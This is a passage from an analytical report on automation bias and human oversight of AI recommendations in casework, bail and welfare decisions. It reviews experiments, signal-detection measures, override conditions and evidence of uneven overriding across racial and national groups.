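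*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind with 359 people in a university laboratory. The participants attempted seven puzzles that each suggest a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the study, 121 participants worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

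| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

The 14-point drop relative to the group without a chatbot is good evidence of automation bias, because it reflects mistakes that people would not otherwise have made. The drop probably understates the effect on those who asked for advice, since participants consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

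Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". When participants consulted the chatbot, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. The 79.8 percent figure is harder to interpret than the 14-point fall. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are already tempted to give, so some participants would have given them unaided. Participants also chose when to consult the chatbot, and presumably did so more often when they were stuck.

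Other experiments compare wrong advice with right advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

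Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference in those cases would be about twice as large. Because no doctors worked without AI, the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice made their reasoning worse than it would have been on their own or only failed to improve it. The 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to errors in the advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every doctor had received it.

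A third comparison replaces the AI's advice with identical advice from a person. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10, and said that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI. A checklist marked each of the exercise's five parts as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

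When the grade of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if the 5 was labeled as a colleague's, and about 1.6 points if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.3 points, or 22 percent of the gap with the colleague label. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

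These results suggest that much of the problem has little to do with machines. Teachers were already a long way from the fair grade when the wrong grade came from a colleague, presumably because people move towards a number they are shown, whatever its source. The AI label added a smaller error, but in cases where the mistake hurt the pupil. The equivalent in a welfare office is a wrong recommendation to refuse or stop a payment. Megalokonomou's explanation, quoted in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The teachers' ratings of the grader's ability support this, although they gave those ratings after grading and may have been justifying their grades.

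The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The estimates for the groups overlap, so this is weak evidence that such people are worse at oversight, but it is a reason not to assume they are better.

The teachers' behavior also does not fully fit Skitka's conclusion that people make errors because they do not check. The checklist was part of the material they had to read, and they had no other task to distract them. Some may have skipped it, but others probably saw that four of the five answers were correct and still hesitated to give a grade far from the AI's.

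### Sensitivity and criterion

An officer who rejects more wrong recommendations may have become better at recognising them, or just more suspicious of all recommendations. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every recommendation looks suspicious to the officer to some degree, and that she rejects those above her personal threshold. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

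The calculation uses the rates at which the officer rejects wrong recommendations (40 percent in this caseload) and right ones (4 percent). A standard statistical function, z, converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives −0.25 for 40 percent and −1.75 for 4 percent.

Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the difference between the two positions:

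d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.04) = −0.25 + 1.75 = 1.5

This means the average wrong recommendation looks 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious to the officer than the average right one. Given one of each, she would pick out the wrong one about six times in seven. A d-prime of 0 means she cannot tell them apart, as with the officer who rejects 58 recommendations at random.

The criterion, c, describes her threshold:

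c = −½ × [z(0.40) + z(0.04)] = −½ × (−0.25 − 1.75) = 1.0

A criterion of 0 puts the reviewer's threshold for rejection halfway between the average right recommendation and the average wrong one. A criterion of 1.0 puts it one standard deviation higher, so she rejects a recommendation only when it looks very suspicious. With a negative criterion, she rejects recommendations readily.

The table shows what happens to the same caseload if one of the two numbers changes.

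| Officer | d′ | c | Wrong recommendations caught (of 50) | Right recommendations rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the caseload | 1.5 | 1.0 | 20 | 38 |
| More suspicious | 1.5 | 0 | 39 | 215 |
| Better at telling them apart | 2.5 | 1.0 | 30 | 12 |

If a manager only tells officers to be more sceptical, the results would probably be close to those in the second row. Officers would catch nearly twice as many errors but reject more than 200 correct recommendations. To achieve the results in the third row, they need better information or more skill.

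An officer can have a high criterion without automation bias. When only one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a sensible officer needs a strong reason to reject one, and how strong depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong recommendation is k times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the criterion that minimises total harm is the natural logarithm of 19/k, divided by d-prime, where 19 is the ratio of right to wrong recommendations. For this officer, a criterion of 1.0 is best if k is about 4. If k is 19, her criterion should be 0. A k that high is easy to believe when the recommendation is to detain someone or return them to a country where they face torture. Whether she is too trusting therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about how harmful each kind of mistake is.

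Applied to Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where participants rejected 20.2 percent of the wrong answers and 7.3 percent of the right ones, the formulas give a d-prime of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 1.1. The participants were roughly as reluctant to reject as the officer in the caseload, but much worse at knowing when they should. (Pooling many people's answers in this way can distort both numbers, so they are only a rough guide.)

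The measures are more useful for Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice and 7.8 percent of the right advice, compared with 20.0 and 12.4 percent among the others. Their d-prime was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others, while their criterion was only slightly lower, at 0.8 compared with 1.0. Payment and feedback mostly made people better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. The design cannot separate the effects of payment and feedback.

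Time pressure seems to remove what little ability people had to tell right advice from wrong. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, participants with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 67.4 percent of the right advice and 72.3 percent of the wrong advice. But participants without a time limit were not reliably better at distinguishing the two, so the experiment does not prove that time pressure was the cause.

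### Giving up "I don't know"

An officer who decides that she does not know enough to accept or reject can ask the claimant for documents, telephone an employer or refer the case to a colleague. The British duty to inquire requires authorities to take reasonable steps of this kind, but neither d-prime nor the criterion measures whether officers still take them.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that the language model they used would nearly always be wrong. Any increase in answers would be hard to defend as sensible reliance on a good tool.

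In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 percent. In a repeat with AI answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. When people were not paid for accuracy, those with AI answered 9.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for those without it. The AI must therefore have replaced some answers that people would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who were not paid for accuracy reported an average confidence of 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

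In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice less often and answered more accurately. But in the experiment that reminded them of the payments before every question, those with AI still declined only 8 percent of the questions, while those without it declined 41 percent. The last experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as most decision support does, and the results were similar.

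The comparison with casework is limited because declining to answer a film question has no consequences, while an officer who asks for more documents creates work for herself and delay for the claimant. She may therefore be even less willing than the participants to admit that she does not know, with or without AI. But she can often find the missing fact. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere.

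### From quizzes and classrooms to casework

The chatbots in these experiments made far more errors than most offices would tolerate. Half of the answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and nearly all were wrong in Marcoccia and colleagues'. Officers who see one wrong recommendation in 20 have fewer occasions to become suspicious, and a system's good record encourages trust, so they may catch a smaller share of its errors than the participants did. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether an AI that was usually right would reduce people's willingness to say "I don't know" as much. In that case, it would often be reasonable for people to stop saying it.

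Officers' motivation also differs from that of study participants. The participants who resisted bad advice best were paid for accuracy and learned immediately when they were wrong. Officers seldom get such feedback and risk blame for overrides that turn out badly, so an ordinary office should probably expect less improvement than Shaw and Nave achieved. Officers may take more care than quiz participants because their mistakes harm someone else, but they may not care equally about everyone, and stereotypes can affect which recommendations they believe.

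Expertise does not seem to prevent these errors. Professional pilots, doctors and teachers have all made them in their own fields. But officers have resources that none of these experiments provided, such as an interview with the affected person or a week to think. The results apply best to an officer who has only a score, a file and a few minutes.

These measures are hardest to apply to decisions with no agreed right answer. A puzzle has a solution, and an auditor can often establish what a benefit claimant earned. But if an officer accepts a recommendation to disbelieve an asylum applicant, there may be no way to find out whether the recommendation was wrong, and then nobody can calculate either of the rates the measures need.

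A public body should therefore not assume that its own officers would follow 79.8 percent of wrong recommendations, or any other figure from a laboratory. It has to measure how often they reject recommendations that it knows to be wrong, using a good number of these. If officers reject 20 of 50 known errors, the true rate probably lies between about 28 and 54 percent. If they reject 4 of only 10, the range is about 17 to 69 percent, which is too wide to show whether a change in training or workload made any difference.

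## Uneven overriding and discrimination

The share of known errors that officers reject is an average over everyone whose case they decide, so it does not show which people benefit from the rejections. An officer who rejects 20 of 50 wrong recommendations may reject most of those about one group of people and few of those about another.

### Equal accuracy, unequal overrides

Suppose all 1,000 recommendations in the caseload are to stop a benefit. Every override is then lenient, because the officer keeps paying someone the system would have cut off. Suppose also that 500 recommendations concern claimants from group A and 500 concern claimants from group B, and that 25 in each group are wrong because the claimant is entitled to the money.

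| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| Override rate | 8.0% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Over-reliance rate | 52% | 68% | 60% |

The totals are the same as before, but 17 entitled people in group B lose their benefit, compared with 13 in group A. In group A, 28 people keep money they are not entitled to, compared with 10 in group B. The override rate of 5.8 percent does not show these differences, and it looks healthy when 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong.

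The officer is about equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in both groups, with a d-prime of roughly 1.5 for each, but her criterion is about 0.8 for group A and 1.25 for group B. She therefore requires a stronger reason to give someone in group B the benefit of the doubt, and she may not know it.

Real recommendations are often less accurate for one group than for another. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that the tools leave out race but typically include age, which correlates with race in American criminal data. Unequal accuracy changes which override rates are fair. If 15 of 500 recommendations for group A and 35 of 500 for group B were wrong, a perfect officer would override 3 percent in group A and 7 percent in group B. A manager who insisted on equal rates would make the officer's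 decisions worse.

### Selective adherence and automation bias

One possible cause of uneven overriding is selective adherence, the tendency to follow recommendations more readily when they fit a stereotype or a prior view. Researchers can test for it by keeping the advice the same and changing the person it is about. Tests for automation bias, such as the experiment with Greek teachers, can instead keep the case the same and change the source of the advice.

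*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports both tests, conducted in the Netherlands. Participants imagined they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told all participants that the score was 95 percent accurate, but told some that an algorithm had produced it and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

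In the second and third studies, the teacher with the lowest score had either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The researchers analysed the name's effect only among participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
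| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the consultants' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed the score against a Moroccan-Dutch teacher | Not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Followed the score against a Dutch teacher | Not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |

None of the studies found automation bias. The citizens treated the two sources alike, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. In every study, most participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. These results do not contradict the experiments with pilots and students, because the citizens and civil servants made a single decision with the conflicting evidence in front of them and no other work to do. They also had no chance to get used to an accurate system, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc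 expect people to defer more once they have.

The evidence for selective adherence comes from the second study and is fragile. The gap between 12.3 and 8.6 percent amounts to about a dozen people. It is statistically significant by the usual standard only in a test for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.04), not in a test for an effect in either direction (p = 0.08). When the researchers excluded people who had not read the task properly, the figures fell to 9.5 and 7 percent, and the gap was no longer significant.

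The researchers had also predicted that an algorithm would strengthen the stereotype's effect by giving prejudice a neutral-looking justification. Instead, the gap between the two groups of teachers was larger when the advice came from consultants. With consultants' advice, participants followed the score against 12.9 percent of the Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 6.2 percent of the Dutch ones, compared with 11.6 and 10.6 percent with the algorithm's advice. This difference between the sources could be due to chance, but the study provides very little evidence of selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

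The civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. They answered about a month after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefit scandal, and a third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made them more alert to discrimination, at least for a time. The civil servants may also have given the answers they thought looked best, particularly since the panel that invited them had links to the government. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, and only greater alertness to discrimination would help a real claimant.

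### Preferences and employers' norms

An officer can also treat groups differently because she or her employer prefers some applicants to others. The Joint Research Centre's experiment, which found professionals no more inclined to follow a fair system than an unfair one, measured both influences. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants did arithmetic for five minutes and decided how much money to return to a lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones left them out.

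Next, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw the fair system's grades and 477 saw the generic system's. Those who saw grades knew which system they came from, and those with the generic system read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

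Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, their preference for women disappeared, but their preference for Germans did not shrink. With the generic system, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning and the power to override did not protect the people the system rated lower.

This happened even though the professionals did not follow either system closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the grades. A system can therefore change which group loses out even if no one defers to it in most cases.

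Before choosing, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Sixty percent preferred Germans, although Italian participants tended to prefer Italians. People chose in line with these preferences, but no more so with either system than without AI. This suggests that they brought the same preferences to the choice whether or not they had AI, and that the system's influence was additional. The paper draws a stronger conclusion than this result supports, namely that professionals overrode the fair system to favour the applicants they preferred and followed the generic one more often when its recommendations matched their preferences.

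Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. Like many employers, the experiment also rewarded them for picking high performers but not for treating applicants equally. The thirteen professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions turned out.

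Human discretion can also make a system's results fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares manual search by recruiters, automated matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the automated lists, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. The study covers gender only. Together with the experiment, it suggests that the effect of oversight depends on whether the people or the system are more biased, and on how much of the choosing people do.

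### When a score pushes harder against one group

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) studied a less obvious route to discrimination, in which people react differently to increases and decreases in risk. In June 2018 they asked 554 Americans, recruited online, to estimate how likely defendants were to commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles, which included the defendant's race. Some also saw a risk score calculated from the defendant's age, type of offence and record, but not race.

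Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing average estimates for the same defendant:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average estimate by people who did not see the score, t is the average estimate by people who did, and r is the score. If people estimate a risk of 30 percent without the score, the score is 40 percent, and people who see it estimate 37 percent, the influence is (37 − 30)/(40 − 30), or 0.7. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it.

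When the score was lower than participants' unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants thus followed an unfavorable score more closely when the defendant was Black, which fits the definition of selective adherence.

They also departed from the score in different directions.

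| Participant's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

People departed from the score equally often for each race, but an auditor who counted upward and downward departures separately would find a gap between the races.

Race did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen accounted for other facts about the defendants. Participants raised their estimates for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already included those facts, so participants counted them twice. Officers can make this mistake without being prejudiced, and an office could reduce it by listing the facts that a score already includes.

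The participants were not judges, and the effects were small. A higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. A more recent parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), tested explanations that highlight racial bias in the AI's recommendations. They had a slightly positive effect on people's decisions. Differences by race were still typically larger than differences by sex, although participants had received no warning about sex bias.

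### Kentucky's judges

The best-known real example comes from Kentucky, where a law of June 2011 recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail. Most judges could already see whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, so the main change was the recommendation, which applied to the same scores regardless of race.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) analysed about 142,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Before the law took effect, judges released Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores without money bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges more often overrode the recommendation with the harsher option, money bail, for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores.

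Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some gap would have appeared even if every judge had followed the recommendation. Albright calculates that this gap would have been 3.3 percentage points. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had changed their decisions less, for defendants of both races.

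In a hypothetical example, one judge has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and after seeing the recommendations she raises the release rate for both groups by 20 percentage points. Another judge has 500 of each and raises the rate for both by 5 points. Across the two courts, the release rate rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants. A review of either judge alone would miss this gap, because each judge raised the rate equally for both groups.

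Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, since they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Kentucky elects its judges, who may have expected less protection in racially mixed counties. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. The link between a judge's caseload and response is no longer statistically significant once Albright accounts for whether the county is rural.

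Kentucky replaced the scoring tool in July 2013. The later research leaves the question of race less settled than the 2024 figures suggest. Albright (2025), a revised version of the same paper, estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, but its main text has no section on race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find substantial gaps in research on how responses vary between judges, and nearly all the evidence is American.

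### What an office needs to record

To find uneven overriding, an office has to record several facts about every recommendation, including the ones that officers accept.

| Record | What the office could miss without it |
|---|---|
| The affected person's group | Officers override in favour of one group more often |
| The direction of the override | Equal override rates hide harsher decisions for one group |
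| The later outcome | Officers demand stronger reasons before helping one group |
| The officer and the office | Each officer treats groups alike, but offices differ |

Whether an override is harsher or more lenient than the recommendation matters even before anyone compares groups. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises a study in which judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants, but 54 percent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. A single override rate would combine harsh decisions with lenient ones and would vary with the mix of low-risk and high-risk defendants.

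In the two-group caseload, the override rates would give the first warning of unequal treatment. If the officer treated the groups alike, a gap as large as 8.0 against 3.6 percent would arise by chance about three times in 1,000. The gap in wrong recommendations caught, 12 of 25 against 8 of 25, would arise by chance about one time in four. An office that waited for a statistically significant difference in errors caught could wait a long time, while people in group B went on losing benefits. It should treat the gap in overrides as a reason to examine the files.

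Outcomes can help explain the gap. Of the officer's 40 overrides in group A, 12 (30 percent) were correct, compared with 8 of 18 (44 percent) in group B. Her overrides succeeded more often in group B because she required a stronger case before overriding there, so the higher rate does not mean that she served group B better. This comparison works best when the two groups have a similar mix of clear and doubtful cases, as they do here.

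Records of later outcomes in bail cases are also incomplete, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, gives the example of Keith White, whose bail a Kentucky judge set at $7,500 in 2018. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Researchers can partly solve this problem where courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, so the most lenient judges' cases show how often defendants commit misconduct when nearly all are released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this method to estimate the average risk of misconduct for Black and white defendants in New York City. They attribute two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates to the unequal effect of the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk.

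A welfare office has an easier method, because it can usually find out afterwards whether someone was entitled to a payment. It can re-examine a random sample of accepted and overridden recommendations from each group, using reviewers who do not know the recommendation or the first officer's decision.

The office can do none of this without knowing who belongs to which group, and collecting that information is risky, as the Dutch tax office's fine over nationality data shows. An office that wants to monitor overrides by ethnicity or nationality therefore needs a lawful basis for holding the data, and it should store the data where auditors can use it but officers deciding cases cannot see it.

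## Whether adding a person makes decisions more accurate

Most oversight rules rest on the assumption that adding an officer makes decisions more accurate than the AI's alone. An office can test this by re-examining the cases in which its officers overrode the AI. A person may be worth having for other reasons, such as hearing an objection, but accuracy is the easiest benefit to measure.

### The override condition

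Suppose the AI's recommendations are wrong in a share e of cases. The officer catches a share c of the wrong recommendations and overturns a share f of the right ones. (This c is not the criterion from signal detection theory.) On average she corrects c × e errors per case and creates f × (1 − e) new ones, so she improves on the AI only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

In the caseload of 1,000 recommendations, e is 0.05, c is 0.40 and f is 0.04. The left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.038, so she corrects 20 errors and creates 38. She also accepts 30 wrong recommendations, which brings the total to 68 errors, compared with 50 under full automation.

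She makes decisions more accurate only if more than half of her overrides are right. Here only 20 of 58 are, or 34 percent. An office can run this test with little work because it needs to re-examine only the overrides, not the 942 recommendations she accepted.

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. With the same c and f, this officer helps only if the AI is wrong in more than 9.1 percent of cases. If it were wrong in 20 percent of 1,000 cases, she would correct 80 errors and create 32, leaving 152 errors instead of 200.

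She could also make fewer errors than the AI without getting better at recognising its mistakes. With her d-prime of 1.5, she would make the fewest errors by overriding only the recommendations she finds most suspicious. Out of every 1,000 recommendations, she would then reject about 6 wrong ones and 3 right ones, leaving about 47 errors. But because she would accept the other 991, an outsider could easily think she approves everything without reading it.

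### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting errors gives a wrongful detention and a mistaken release equal weight. If accepting a wrong recommendation does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the officer reduces total harm when k × c × e is greater than f × (1 − e). For this officer, that requires k to be greater than 1.9.

Suppose a wrongful detention counts as much as five mistaken releases. The table compares a caseload in which the AI always recommends detention with one in which it always recommends release.

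| Recommendation | Harm under full automation | Harm with the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | 50 wrongful detentions = 250 | 30 wrongful detentions + 38 mistaken releases = 188 |
| Release | 50 mistaken releases = 50 | 30 mistaken releases + 38 wrongful detentions = 220 |

The officer makes 68 errors in both cases, but her overrides reduce the harm by a quarter when they release people and more than quadruple it when they detain people. A court that accepts this weighting has good reason to make overrides towards release easy and to require stronger grounds for overrides towards detention. Someone other than the software's supplier should choose the weighting.

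### What experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved on the better of the two when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and did worse when the AI alone was more accurate.

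*AutoAnalysis* (2026) presents a newer meta-analysis, in which AI agents find the studies, extract the results and update the estimate as new research appears. It estimates the gap at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the difference between the two estimates is weak evidence that human-AI combinations have got worse.

Both comparisons set a high standard, because a person and an AI together can be less accurate than the better of the two and still more accurate than the person alone. If an officer working alone would get 80 of the 1,000 cases wrong, the AI's help reduces her errors to 68. A welfare office that compares this result only with her earlier work will call the system a success. The comparison with the 50 errors the AI makes alone matters if full automation is a lawful alternative.

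In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people overturn good recommendations because they want to contribute something, particularly when they are responsible for the result, and because they underestimate how accurate the system is. Both tendencies would raise f. They are compatible with automation bias, which lowers c, because the same officer can overturn some good recommendations and accept some bad ones.

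Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found signs of this in an experiment they summarise in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. Sele and Chugunova matched the estimates so that both gave almost the same advice.

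When students had to accept the estimate as it stood, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. The evidence is weaker for algorithmic advice in particular, where the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant.

The pattern of adjustments is more worrying than the average, because people usually defend human review as a way to stop the worst mistakes. Students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than estimates with small ones, and when they did adjust those with large errors, they changed them less. However, they had only a short profile to work from, so they may have been unable to tell which estimates were far off.

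### Bail decisions with and without a risk score

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that an arrested person will commit a new crime or miss a court date. In real hearings, court commissioners decided whether to release people on a signature or demand cash bail. They saw the assessment and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

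Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, commissioners released 45 percent on a signature when they saw the score and 58 percent when they did not. Across the whole trial, 28 percent of people whose commissioners saw the score committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent of the others. This difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness.

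Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If that estimate is right, even perfect predictions could have prevented few offences.

The score was never used alone to decide a case in the trial, but Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) assessed that option in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data on 1,891 cases. A mistake meant demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or not demanding it from someone who would have behaved badly without it. Nobody can observe how a person would have behaved under a different decision, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the score could have had, given the data.

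Seeing the score did not significantly change how often the commissioners made mistakes. Following the score alone would have led to needless demands for cash bail more often than the commissioners' decisions did. For new violent crime, the data favour the commissioner deciding without the score, even if a needless demand for cash counts only 0.35 times as much as the opposite mistake, which is not demanding cash from someone who then offends. For missed court dates, a needless demand has to count at least 1.63 times as much as the opposite mistake before the data clearly favour the commissioner. The data did not clearly favour the score at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioners when it used the same facts as the score, but this is weak evidence about current models.

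A study of bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States suggests the opposite. To separate a judge's skill from her leniency, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares her decisions with those the algorithm would have made at the same release rate. If she released 80 percent of defendants, the algorithm would have released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Since the judge and the algorithm detain the same number of people, leniency cannot explain a difference in the results. The study uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

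Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 percent of judges outperformed the algorithm. They used the facts in the score much as their colleagues did, but used other information differently. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, according to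 NBER.

The two places used different tools, which may explain much of the conflict. Dane County's score sorted people poorly, and its recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' own decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues included that harshness in their test, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed any difference in harshness by holding the release rate fixed. A public body therefore cannot assume that either result applies to it and has to compare its own officers with its own system. Its best officers may deserve more freedom to override the system than the rest.

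*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compares judges who usually followed recommendations to release with judges who seldom did. The first group freed more than three times as many defendants, but defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. If the groups otherwise saw similar defendants, overriding recommendations to release kept many people in jail without making anyone safer.

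### Call workers who ignored faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a record. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off.

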